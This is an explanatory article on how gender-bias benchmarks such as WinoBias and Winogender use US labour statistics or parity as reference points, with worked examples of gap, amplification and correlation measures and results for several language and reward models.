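# Labour statistics and parity as reference points in gender-bias benchmarks

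## What the benchmarks test and what a reference point does

Gender-bias benchmarks are sets of test sentences that researchers use to check whether a language system treats women and men differently. Many test whether a system ties "he" or "she" to an occupation because of gender when the sentence gives no reason to. Two such benchmarks appeared independently in 2018, in papers that share the main title *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced WinoBias, and Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues introduced Winogender.

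To call a result biased, a researcher has to compare it with a reference point, which many papers call a "baseline". The reference point may be the real percentage of women in the occupation, an even split between women and men, or equal accuracy for both. The choice matters because the same result can look fine against one reference point and bad against another. For example, a system that makes one carpenter in thirty a woman is close to the US workforce but far from an even split.

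### Coreference resolution

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun refers to. Here is a sentence in the style of WinoBias, with two workers and one pronoun:

> The carpenter asked the receptionist for help because she could not open the booking system.

"She" refers to the carpenter, since the person who asks for help is the one who is stuck. The answer would be the same if the pronoun were "he", so the pronoun's gender doesn't help identify the person, but a system may use it anyway.

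In the US figures that Zhao and colleagues used, women were 2% of carpenters and 90% of receptionists. Suppose a system treats the pronoun's gender as evidence in exact proportion to those figures, so that "she" favours the receptionist by 90 to 2, or 45 to 1. Suppose also that the carpenter is the correct answer, but the system reads the rest of the sentence only well enough to favour the carpenter by 10 to 1. The combined odds are then 4.5 to 1 for the receptionist, and the system gives the wrong answer. With "he", gender favours the carpenter by 98 to 10, which agrees with the rest of the sentence, and the system is right. To be right with both pronouns, it would have to read the rest of the sentence well enough to favour the carpenter by more than 45 to 1.

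No system in the 2018 papers computes its answer this way. They picked up gender through hand-written rules, counts of how often a noun occurs with each gender, or word representations learned from text. But the example shows that figures that are true of the workforce can still produce an error about the person in the sentence.

Zhao and colleagues call the "he" version of this sentence pro-stereotypical because its correct answer matches the occupation's majority gender in US statistics. They call the "she" version, whose correct answer does not match, anti-stereotypical.

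People make similar mistakes. Rudinger and colleagues open with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash, his injured son reaches hospital, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother, but most listeners reportedly don't realise this. In the example printed beside the riddle, a rule-based system from Stanford linked "the surgeon" to a male or a neutral pronoun but not to the female one.

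### Where the employment figures come from

The percentages for carpenters and receptionists come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of US households that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency for labour data. The sample is about 60,000 eligible households, according to the BLS's *Employment Situation Technical Note*. The BLS handbook chapter *Current Population Survey* defines the population covered as people aged 16 and over who live in the fifty states or the District of Columbia, excluding prisoners, residents of nursing homes and members of the armed forces on active duty. Interviewers ask what each person did during one week of the month. People count as employed if they did at least an hour of paid work, worked in their own business, or did at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a relative's business. Housework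 in one's own home and volunteering do not count. Each employed person is counted once, under the job that took the most hours.

Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a table of employed people by detailed occupation, which gives the number of workers in each occupation and the percentages who are women, by race and by Hispanic ethnicity. In the annual averages for 2025, a set of tables that begins with *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, women were 87.3% of registered nurses, 42.9% of lawyers, 25.9% of surgeons and 3.1% of carpenters. An occupation's employment share is the percentage of its workers who are women, according to official statistics.

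Two other percentages are easy to confuse with it. One is the text share, which is the female percentage of an occupation's gendered mentions in a body of text. Rudinger and colleagues took theirs from a resource that Bergsma and Lin built in 2006 from 85 gigabytes of web news, in which 9.2% of gendered mentions of "doctor" are female. Zhao and colleagues list an employment share of 38% for physicians. Rudinger and colleagues found that the resource gave systematically lower female percentages than BLS did across occupations. Since language systems learn from text, the text share is often a better guess than the employment share at what a system has learned.

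Researchers measure the perceived share by surveying people about how female or male they believe an occupation to be. In ordinary speech a stereotype is a belief, so the perceived share is arguably the closest of these measures to what the word means. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless use employment shares to decide which occupations are stereotypically male or female. That works as long as people's beliefs would lead to the same classification.

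### Sentences with a right answer, and prompts without one

The carpenter sentence is determinate, meaning that a competent reader can work out who "she" is. Rudinger and colleagues checked this for their own sentences by asking crowd workers, who gave the intended answer in 94.9% of 7,200 responses. The correct answer to a determinate sentence doesn't depend on the employment share, so "she" would be the carpenter whether women were 2% of carpenters or 50%.

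The usual reference point here is accuracy parity, which means that the model is right equally often whichever gender the pronoun has. A system can have equal overall accuracy for both pronouns even if it relies only on gender. For example, a system might always link "he" to the carpenter and "she" to the receptionist. If each pronoun refers to each worker half the time in the test sentences, the system gets half of the "he" sentences and half of the "she" sentences right. The difference appears only when a researcher looks at each occupation separately, or compares pro-stereotypical with anti-stereotypical sentences, on which this system scores 100% and 0% respectively.

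Now take an ambiguous sentence:

> The carpenter spoke to the receptionist while she was waiting for the lift.

Either the carpenter or the receptionist could be waiting for the lift. Since the sentence has no correct answer, a researcher can only count how often the system picks each worker and compare the result with an outside standard. One such standard is output parity, which requires the model to associate an occupation equally with women and men. Here, the system would have to pick the carpenter as often for "she" as for "he". It could still prefer whichever worker comes first in the sentence, as long as it did so equally for both pronouns. Employment shares give a very different standard. If carpenters and receptionists wait for lifts equally often, then 90 out of every 92 women waiting are receptionists, and a system that follows the statistics should pick the receptionist for "she"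 about 98% of the time. A researcher might also want the system to reply that the sentence is unclear, if the test allows that reply. Each of these standards can be defended, so the choice of reference point matters much more for ambiguous sentences than for determinate ones.

Output parity also makes sense for determinate sentences, but it is a weak requirement there. If the test set uses "he" and "she" equally often for each occupation, a system with perfect accuracy automatically satisfies both parities, and so does one that answers by coin flip. This is one reason to report accuracy alongside any measure of parity.

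In free generation, the system continues a prompt such as "The woman works as a ...". Again, no continuation is correct. The employment share of registered nurses, 87.3%, is easy to misapply here because it is the fraction of nurses who are women. The relevant figure is the fraction of employed women who are nurses. In the 2025 averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 3.08 million of the 76.9 million employed women were registered nurses, or 4.0%. For men, the same calculation gives 0.5%. A system that matched the US workforce would write "registered nurse" at about these rates, while under output parity the two rates would be equal. The 87.3% applies if the prompt names the occupation ("The nurse said that ...") and the researcher counts which pronoun follows.

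### Three roles of an employment figure

The practice of comparing gender associations in language systems with BLS figures comes largely from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published in *Science* in 2017. They studied word embeddings. One of the three explains in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, that an embedding turns each word into a point in a space of 300 dimensions, so that words with similar meanings lie near each other. Caliskan and colleagues measured whether the word for an occupation lay nearer to female or male words, and compared the result with the percentage of women in that occupation. More broadly, the paper found that embeddings trained on ordinary web text reproduce a range of biases known from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test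 that infers associations from how quickly people sort words.

An embedding gives no answers that anyone could mark right or wrong, so it was natural to compare it with an outside figure. Rudinger and colleagues then took 50 of their 60 occupations from the supplement to that paper. Their sentences and those of Zhao and colleagues do have right answers, but both groups still used employment figures. A benchmark can use these figures in three ways.

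Employment figures can serve as labels. Zhao and colleagues use the percentage of women in each of 40 occupations to classify twenty as male and twenty as female, and then to classify sentences as pro-stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. For this purpose, it matters only whether the figure is above or below 50%. Carpenters at 2% and salespeople at 48% get the same label, as do editors at 52% and secretaries at 95%. A ten-point error in the figure for carpenters would not change their label, but a three-point error in the figure for editors could.

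A reference point can also be a variable with which researchers correlate their results, as Caliskan and colleagues and Rudinger and colleagues do. This comparison uses the whole range of values, but only in relative terms. Suppose three occupations have female employment shares of 10%, 50% and 90%. One model gives them female associations of 40%, 50% and 60%, and another gives 0%, 50% and 100%. Both correlate perfectly with the employment shares, though the first model greatly understates the differences between the occupations and the second exaggerates them. So a high correlation shows that a model's associations follow the pattern of the labour market, but not that they are the right size, let alone that the model ought to have them.

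Finally, the figure can be a target. A researcher who uses it this way measures statistical alignment, which is how closely a model's gender associations match employment shares, and counts a miss in either direction as an error. If the target for carpenters is 3.1% women, a model that makes 20% of them women fails, and one that makes half of them women misses by much more. Neither WinoBias nor Winogender uses employment figures this way. A system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and a perfect system on Winogender shows no difference between "she" and "he" for any occupation.

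Disputes about these benchmarks often arise because someone mistakes the role of a figure. Suppose a system links "she" to the receptionist in the first example sentence, and someone defends it on the ground that 90% of receptionists are women. This defence treats the figure as a target, but the benchmark uses it only as a label, to assign the sentence to a group. The system was wrong because it misidentified who needed help.

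A reference point can start to shift from one role to another within a single paper. Rudinger and colleagues write that the systems they tested "reinforce and magnify real-world occupational gender disparities". One of their examples is the manager: women were 38.5% of US managers in the figures they used, and the three systems predicted no female managers at all. This is amplification, meaning that a model's association is further from an even split than the employment share is, in the same direction. Amplification is measured from the employment share, but a system that made 38.5% of managers women would not necessarily do well on Winogender, although a reader could easily conclude that it would. Winogender's sentences use "she" and "he" equally often for every occupation and each has an intended answer, so a system that got them all right would link "the manager" to "she" as often as to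 "he".

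## How WinoBias and Winogender use US employment figures

### WinoBias: design and first results

Zhao and colleagues took 40 occupations and their employment shares from the 2017 Current Population Survey and wrote 3,160 sentences using them, half for development and half for testing. Each sentence mentions two workers, one in an occupation labelled male and one in an occupation labelled female. Each sentence has a version with a male pronoun and a version with a female pronoun, and every occupation is the correct answer equally often.

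The sentences follow two templates. In a Type 1 sentence, such as the one about the carpenter and the booking system, the grammar allows both answers, and the reader needs some knowledge of the world. In a Type 2 sentence, the grammar is enough:

> The carpenter met the receptionist and thanked her for the directions.

"Her" cannot refer to the carpenter, because English would then require "herself". Zhao and colleagues therefore expected systems to do better on Type 2 sentences. They require a system to pass on each type separately, so one that treats both pronouns alike only in Type 2 sentences fails. They add that failing shows gender bias, but passing doesn't rule it out.

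The rule speaks of accuracy, but the paper reports F1, the usual measure for coreference systems, which are free to leave a pronoun unlinked. F1 combines precision P, the share of the system's links that are correct, with recall R, the share of the correct links that the system finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, a system that finds 60 of 100 correct links and adds 20 wrong ones has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 66.7. Zhao and colleagues tested three systems on the development sentences (some gaps differ by 0.1 from the rounded scores):

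| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Gap | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |
| Feature-based | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |

The average of the six gaps is 21.1 points. The neural system was the best published at the time, but its Type 1 score fell from 76.0 to 49.4 when only the pronoun's gender changed.

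Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. The neural and feature-based systems were trained on OntoNotes, a collection of annotated texts in which over 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun are male. The researchers replaced names with placeholders, added a copy of the texts with all genders swapped, and reduced the gender information in the systems' word embeddings and noun lists. After all three steps, the neural system scored 63.9 on pro-stereotypical and 62.8 on anti-stereotypical Type 1 sentences. It gained 13.4 points on the anti-stereotypical sentences and lost 12.1 on the pro-stereotypical ones, so its average rose only from 62.7 to 63.4. It made about as many mistakes as before, but they no longer depended much on gender. Its score on OntoNotes fell only from 67.7 to 66.3.

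Zhao and colleagues count this as a pass, so a system can meet their parity test while getting more than a third of the Type 1 sentences wrong. They also count the feature-based system as a pass, although its remaining Type 1 gap of 1.9 points was statistically significant on the development sentences. On the test sentences, the gap was 1.7 points and not significant.

Employment figures affect these scores only through the labels. Swapping all forty labels, so that carpenters counted as female and receptionists as male, would change the neural system's original gap from 26.6 to minus 26.6. A system that ignored the pronoun's gender would have a gap of zero under either set of labels. The employment figures therefore determine the direction of the gap, while the researchers chose equal accuracy as the standard.

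### Where the line between male and female occupations falls

WinoBias counts salespeople, at 48% women, as male and editors, at 52%, as female, though few people would call either job stereotypically male or female. A benchmark could instead treat occupations close to 50% as neutral, or replace 50% with women's share of the whole workforce, so that an occupation counts as female if women are more common in it than in employment generally. That share was 47% in 2011, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012), and Peck (2024) gives the same figure in Axios, so 47% is a reasonable threshold for 2017 too.

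Applied to the forty employment shares in the WinoBias paper, these rules give:

| Rule | Labels that change | Male | Neutral | Female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 50% (original) | none | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Neutral from 45% to 55% | salesperson, editor and designer become neutral | 19 | 3 | 18 |
| Neutral from 40% to 60% | analyst, manager and supervisor become neutral as well | 16 | 6 | 18 |
| Line at 47% | salesperson becomes female | 19 | 0 | 21 |

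Even with a neutral band, some occupations fall close to a cutoff. Under the wider band, chief executives, at 39%, still count as male, and accountants and auditors, at 61%, still count as female, but a change of a point or two would make them neutral. With the 47% line, a sentence that pairs a salesperson with a nurse would contain two female occupations, so the pronoun's gender would no longer favour one worker over the other.

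Zhao and colleagues don't give results by occupation, so the effect of removing neutral occupations on the overall gap can only be estimated. The estimate here assumes that each male occupation appears with each female occupation equally often, and that a system's gap on a pair is proportional to the difference between the two employment shares. That difference averages 51 percentage points across all pairs. Removing the sentences that contain a neutral occupation raises it to 55 points under the narrow band and 58 under the wide one, which would raise an overall gap of 21.1 to about 23 or 24. The narrow band would remove about one sentence in seven, and the wide band more than one in four.

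The finding that all three systems were biased almost certainly doesn't depend on the cut-off, but claims about single occupations near the cut-off do. For example, if a system is more accurate when the editor is "she", WinoBias counts this as stereotyping because women's share of editors in a US survey was two percentage points above the cut-off.

### Winogender

Rudinger and colleagues put only one occupation in each sentence. The other person is a participant, such as a passenger, or simply "someone". For each of 60 occupations, they wrote two similar templates, one in which the pronoun refers to the worker and one in which it refers to the participant. For example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though she (the paramedic) "knew it was too late" or even though she (the passenger) "was already dead". Each occupation has two templates, two versions of the participant and three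 pronouns ("she", "he" and "they"), which makes 720 sentences in total.

A majority of the crowd workers who checked the sentences chose the intended answer in 718 of the 720. Both exceptions used "they", so most workers agreed with the intended answer for every sentence with "she" or "he".

Winogender's main score does not require labelling occupations as male or female. For each occupation, Rudinger and colleagues take the percentage of "she" sentences in which a system links the pronoun to the worker and subtract the corresponding percentage for "he" sentences. A score of 100 means that the system always links "she" to the worker and never links "he", and −100 means the opposite. Zero means that the two percentages are equal. A system without errors would score zero for every occupation because both percentages would be 50.

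The score is coarse for any single occupation. Each occupation has only four "she" sentences and four "he" sentences, so one different answer changes the score by 25. The pattern across all 60 occupations is more reliable.

Rudinger and colleagues tested a rule-based, a statistical and a neural system. When they changed only "he" to "she", the rule-based system changed its answer in 68% of cases, the statistical system in 28% and the neural system in 13%. The neural system changed its answer least often partly because it linked most pronouns to the worker (87% of "he" and 80% of "she", when the correct figure for both was 50%), so its low rate may make it look less biased than it is.

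They then correlated the scores with employment shares from 2015 and with text shares from the Bergsma and Lin resource, which the systems use directly. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise in a straight line with the shares, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| System | Correlation with employment share | Correlation with text share | Text correlation × 0.67 |
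|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Statistical | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Neural | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The 0.67 is the correlation between employment shares and text shares. If a system followed the text shares and had no other connection to the labour market, its correlation with employment shares should be roughly the product in the last column. The product almost equals the observed value for the rule-based and statistical systems. The neural system's correlation is slightly higher than the product, but with 60 occupations the difference could easily be chance. So there is little sign that these systems tracked the US workforce beyond what the text shares explain.

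Rudinger and colleagues do use labels in one further analysis, where they call a sentence a "gotcha" if the pronoun's gender points to the wrong answer under a 50% rule. For example, a sentence is a gotcha if "he" refers to the librarian, since most librarians are women, or if "she" refers to the participant and the occupation is at least half female. All three systems did worse on these sentences, for both pronouns. The rule-based system's accuracy on "she" fell from 38.3% to 10.0%, the statistical system's accuracy on "he" from 61.7% to 40.0%, and the neural system's accuracy on "she" from 50.8% to 36.7%. The comparison works like the one in WinoBias, and the label of an occupation close to 50% is doubtful for the same reason.

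#### The manager example

The three systems predicted no female managers, although women were 38.5% of US managers. The text resource helps to explain this, because only 5.18% of its gendered mentions of "manager" are female.

Rudinger and colleagues attribute the drop from 5.18% to zero to the fact that a coreference system must either link a pronoun to the manager or not. If its evidence indicates that managers are usually male, it may reject "she" every time, so the small minority of female managers in the data disappears from the output. Rudinger and colleagues describe this as amplification that builds up from one stage to the next.

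The female percentage falls by about 33 points between the workforce and the news text, and by about 5 points between the text and the systems' output. On these figures, most of the gap between the systems and the labour market was already present in the text.

The zero is based on few answers. Each system processed four sentences with "she" and a manager, and the manager was the correct answer in two of them. The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it can't show how often systems would miss female managers in ordinary text.

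### WinoBias scores of language models

Chatbots don't output coreference links, so researchers turn the sentences into questions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan did this for two OpenAI models in *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias*, published on AI Snake Oil in 2023. They took Type 1 sentences, added a question such as "Who needed help with many pending cases?" and required a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 12% of pro-stereotypical questions and 34% of anti-stereotypical ones, and GPT-4 was wrong on 8% and 26% respectively.

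Kapoor and Narayanan keep the standard of equal accuracy, calling a model biased if it gets more stereotypical than anti-stereotypical questions right. The accuracy gap fell from 22 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 18 for GPT-4, but the ratio between the two error rates rose from 2.8 to 3.2, so which model looks worse depends on the measure. They judged the improvement marginal.

They also note that the one-word rule may have inflated the bias, since the models couldn't reply that a sentence was unclear. However, WinoBias is in a public repository and both models had probably seen it in training, so it would have been hard to tell whether a good score came from memory. Both models are now obsolete, but memorised test sentences are at least as much of a problem for their successors.

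In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the WinoBias sentences, with the two workers as answer options. They collected ten answers per sentence, varying the order of the options. They then repeated the test after inserting errors typical of English learners, such as wrong prepositions, in up to about 30% of the words.

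| Model | Pro-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Anti-stereotypical accuracy (%) | Gap | Gap with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues consider a model unbiased if the gap between its pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical accuracy is zero, which is again accuracy parity. All five models fall short of that standard, including the largest Qwen model, which scores 96.7% on pro-stereotypical sentences and 90.0% on anti-stereotypical ones. The debiased neural system of 2018 passed with F1 scores of 63.9 and 62.8. Because the gap doesn't measure how often a model will misidentify a woman carpenter, the anti-stereotypical accuracy is needed as well.

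The gap shrinks as the models get larger within the Qwen family, from 20.0 to 11.5 to 6.7 points. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are small by 2026 standards, so the table is a poor guide to how leading models would score.

The inserted errors lowered Llama's score by 4.1 points on pro-stereotypical sentences and 9.3 points on anti-stereotypical ones. This helps explain the gap and fits the odds calculation for the carpenter and the receptionist, where the pronoun's gender affects the answer more when a system can extract less from the rest of the sentence. In one anti-stereotypical example, the Mistral model answered correctly without the errors but chose the wrong worker with them, explaining that a housekeeper is typically female and a carpenter male. The same errors did not cause a mistake when the pronoun matched the stereotype.

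### Versions without a right answer

Other researchers have kept the sentences but changed the task, which also changes the reference point. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses a version of WinoBias in which the model fills in a blank where the pronoun was. In one sentence, a developer argues with a designer because someone "did not like the design". Both "he" and "she" are acceptable, so neither answer is wrong. By the paper's measure, a model is fairer when its probabilities for the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped options are closer together.

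This is output parity. The labels still determine which option counts as stereotyped, but a model with a perfect score on the original WinoBias could do badly here, because it could correctly resolve every pronoun it reads and still write "he" for most developers. Scores from the two versions therefore measure different things, even when both are called WinoBias.

Asking a model to choose between two genders can itself bring out a preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found on several other benchmarks that models showed stronger gender preferences when they chose between two options than when they judged one at a time. The two formats no longer differed significantly once the context supplied an answer. The paper scores preferences with a "parity gap", in which zero means that the model favours neither side.

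*The Confidence Trap* (2026) changes the labels instead. For sentences from WinoBias, Winogender and a third dataset, three annotators and an expert decided by majority vote whether the male or the female version was more biased. The expert advised on unfamiliar occupations, such as demographer. These labels reflect the opinions of a few people, so they are closer to a perceived share than to an employment share.

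In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) depart furthest from the original design. They test reward models, which score possible answers during a chatbot's training and so influence what it learns to write. From Winogender they built 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in "she" or "he", and recorded which version each reward model scored higher. Unlike Anthropic's earlier reuse of Winogender, their test doesn't use BLS figures. It doesn't use the correct answers either, since the task doesn't require working out whom the pronoun refers to.

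Their measure is the logarithm of the odds. If a model prefers the female version in a share p of the pairs, the score is

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is zero when p is one half. Skywork-8B scored −1.012, which means that it preferred the female version in 27% of pairs. Eurus-RM-7B scored 0.601, or 65%, and InternLM2-7B 0.423, or 60%. The scores of INF-ORM-70B (47%) and ArmoRM-8B (51%) were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

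Without employment figures or some other labels, this score can't distinguish stereotyping from balance. A reward model that scored "she" higher for thirty mostly female occupations and "he" higher for the other thirty, all mostly male, would have overall log-odds of zero. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also report the size of the preferences for individual occupations, which would reveal such a model, but each reward model uses its own scale, so the sizes can't be compared across models.

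Their own results are a reason for caution, because ArmoRM-8B has the cleanest record of the five models on Winogender but the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentence continuations. The two benchmarks differ in more than their labels, so the missing employment figures may not be the cause of this discrepancy. Prompt wording also affects the scores, as Skywork-8B's moved from −1.012 to −0.440 when the prompt included an explicit instruction to complete the text.

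### New tests built on BLS figures

Several later tests reuse the labour figures with new sentences or prompts. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) takes the 40 WinoBias occupations and has a language model generate new coreference sentences, each with one correct answer. This helps with the problem of models memorising test sentences, but the list of occupations is still based on the US workforce of 2017. The WinoMT test set combines WinoBias and Winogender for machine translation. As used in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), it has 1,584 pro-stereotypical and 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences.

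*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) uses BLS data to sort 40 occupations and counts the pronouns that 22 models generate for them. It reports that almost all models "over-generated" "she" for female-oriented occupations, while "he" dominated in male-oriented ones. "Over-generated" implies a correct amount, which can't be the employment share because the paper treats mirroring society's gender distribution as a sign of bias. By contrast, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares a model's gender attributions for 15 occupations directly with the BLS averages for 2025.

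*Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2025) introduces OccuGender, which avoids the cut-off problem by leaving out occupations with a more even mix of women and men. It includes twenty occupations in which women made up 82.8% to 98.2% of workers in the 2021 BLS figures and twenty in which they made up 1.1% to 15.8%, so no plausible cut-off or neutral band would change an occupation's label.

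The labels in WinoBias and Winogender come from BLS figures, as OccuGender's do. Chen and colleagues present OccuGender's use of these figures as an improvement in objectivity, and say that earlier benchmarks, including these two, relied on the subjective judgement of crowd workers. That is wrong about the labels, and Winogender's crowd workers only checked who the pronouns referred to. OccuGender also involves some judgement, since its creators merged very specific job titles and did not simply take the twenty occupations most dominated by each gender.

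OccuGender has 50 prompt templates. Half are direct requests for a gender, such as an instruction to picture a plumber and name the plumber's gender in one word. The other half are openings of stories about someone in the job, and the researchers measure which pronoun comes next. For each prompt, they compute the probability of male, female and other answers, where "other" includes "they" and "non-binary".

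They tested ten open models, the newest from 2024. On the direct questions about male-dominated occupations, where women averaged 5.6% of workers, the models gave female answers 0.0% to 25.7% of the time. Four of the five models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, stayed below 1%. On female-dominated occupations, where women averaged 89.2% of workers, the models gave female answers 54.1% to 86.9% of the time, all below the employment share.

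The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompts. When they told the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model to write about all genders with equal probability, its male answers for male-dominated occupations fell from 97.8% to 16.4%. Female answers rose only from 0.5% to 7.7%. Most of the decrease in male answers was replaced by gender-neutral or non-binary answers, which reached 75.9%.

Whether that is a success depends on the goal, which Chen and colleagues deliberately leave open. They write that if a developer wants equal treatment of women and men, an ideal model would predict both with equal probability. If the developer wants no assumption about gender at all, neutral answers are better. They print the employment shares beside their results "for reference", but do not propose matching them as a third goal.

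## How the reference point changes the verdict

Chen and colleagues left developers to choose a goal, and simple arithmetic shows how much the verdict depends on that choice. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a "missing-target problem". A model's outputs contain some percentage of women, but neither the outputs, the prompt nor the available statistics determine what that percentage should be, so someone has to choose a target and defend it.

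### The gap formulas

Let s be an occupation's employment share and m the model's female share, meaning the percentage of its gendered outputs for that occupation that are female. Both run from 0 to 100. Then:

parity gap = |m − 50|

statistical gap = |m − s|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Output parity requires a parity gap of zero, and perfect statistical alignment requires a statistical gap of zero.

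If the parity gap is zero, m is 50. If the statistical gap is zero, m equals s. Both can therefore be zero only when s is 50, and none of the 40 occupations in WinoBias has a share of exactly 50%. More generally, the distance from 50 to s can't get any shorter by way of m, so:

|m − 50| + |m − s| ≥ |s − 50|

For nurses, at 90%, the two gaps add up to at least 40 points whatever the model does.

Published measures are often versions of these gaps. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean absolute error between the percentage of each gender in a model's outputs and a target percentage. With two genders, both percentages miss their targets by the same amount, so this error is the statistical gap when the target comes from official statistics and the parity gap when the target is an even split.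 *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* squares the deviations from a uniform distribution over pronouns. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so one gap of 40 points counts as much as four gaps of 20.

The verdict also depends on whether neutral outputs are counted. With Chen and colleagues' equal-probability instruction, Llama 3's answers for male-dominated occupations were 16.4% male, 7.7% female and otherwise neutral or non-binary. Women make up 32% of the gendered answers, which is closer to an even split (18 points away) than to their average employment share of 5.6% (26 points away). If all answers are counted, women's share falls to 7.7%, which is only 2 points from the employment share and 42 from an even split. Zheng and colleagues avoid this confusion by leaving out the outputs they can't classify and reporting separately how many they could.

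Amplification adds a direction:

amplification = m − s if s is above 50, and s − m if s is below 50

A negative value means the model leans less than the workforce does, or leans the other way. The formula is undefined when s is exactly 50, because the workforce then has no lean for a model to amplify.

### Three occupations

Here is an invented model, with employment shares from WinoBias:

| Occupation | s | m | Parity gap | Statistical gap | Amplification |
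|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 75 | 25 (too many women) | 15 (too few women) | −15 |
| CEO | 39 | 25 | 25 (too few women) | 14 (too few women) | +14 |
| Carpenter | 2 | 20 | 30 (too few women) | 18 (too many women) | −18 |

For nurses, the two reference points lead to opposite verdicts. The model produces too many female nurses for a researcher who wants an even split, and too few for one who wants a match with the workforce. A change that brings the model closer to one reference point takes it further from the other. Someone who objects only to amplification would have no complaint, because the share of women among the model's nurses is smaller than in the nursing workforce.

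The carpenter result shows the opposite pattern. The model makes one carpenter in five a woman, which is ten times the real share but well short of half. Of the three results, this one is furthest from both the real share and parity, yet the model does not amplify the real imbalance.

For CEOs, both researchers find too few women. Raising m from 25 to 39 would shrink both gaps and remove the amplification. The researchers would start to disagree only above 39, because each further point would bring the model closer to parity but further from the workforce figure.

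The verdicts conflict, then, when m lies between s and 50, and agree when a model amplifies the workforce's imbalance. Amplification is therefore useful to measure even when people disagree about the right target, since reducing it is an improvement on either view.

Little of this is visible in the averages. The model's mean parity gap is 26.7 points, its mean statistical gap is 15.7 and its mean amplification is −6.3. Someone who saw only the mean amplification would conclude that the model understates the labour market's imbalances, which is false for CEOs.

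The verdict is also the same under both reference points when a model reverses the workforce's pattern. Zheng and colleagues prompted each of six models 30 times to create a CEO in the United States, and 77% to 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. They list three possible comparisons for the share of women: 33.0% among current US chief executives, 49.8% in the resident population and 50% for an even split. All three are below 77%, so every model produced too many female CEOs by any of these comparisons. Only the size of the error changes, from 27–50 percentage points against an even split to 44–67 against the workforce.

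The amplification formula gives −44 to −67 for these CEOs. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) interprets negative values of a similar measure as a sign that the model dampens the bias in its data. That fits the invented nurses but not these CEOs, for whom the imbalance has switched to the other gender and grown.

### An even model and a matching model

Suppose that one model makes exactly half of the workers in every occupation women, and another matches women's percentage share of employment, s, in every occupation. Each model is perfect by its own standard but off by |s − 50| percentage points in each occupation by the other's. Over WinoBias's 40 occupations, these differences add up to 1,019 points, or an average of 25.5 per occupation.

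The table adds four more invented models and applies them all to the same 40 occupations.

| Invented model | Mean parity gap | Mean statistical gap | Mean amplification | Correlation of m with s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women everywhere | 0 | 25.5 | −25.5 | undefined |
| Same as the workforce | 25.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Halfway between those two | 12.7 | 12.7 | −12.7 | 1 |
| 45% plus a tenth of s | 2.5 | 22.9 | −22.9 | 1 |
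| Only the majority gender | 50 | 24.5 | +24.5 | 0.87 |
| Only men | 50 | 50.6 | −25.5 | undefined |

A compromise between labour statistics and parity still misses both. The halfway model is off by an average of 12.7 points under each standard, and by the inequality above, no model's two averages can sum to less than 25.5 points.

The model that uses only the majority gender makes every carpenter and salesperson a man and every editor and nurse a woman. This is about as stereotyped as a model can be, but its mean statistical gap is slightly smaller than that of the model with half women in every occupation, because 21 of the 40 occupations have shares of women below 25% or above 75%, which are closer to 0 or 100 than to 50. A researcher who reported only the statistical gap would therefore rank complete stereotyping just ahead of complete balance. Mean amplification distinguishes the two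 models, at +24.5 for the stereotyped one and −25.5 for the balanced one.

Mean amplification also has a weakness, since any model with the same female share in every occupation scores −25.5, whatever that share is. A model that produces only men therefore gets the same score as one that produces half women. The all-male model amplifies the imbalance in the twenty male occupations and reverses it in the twenty female ones, and the two effects partly cancel.

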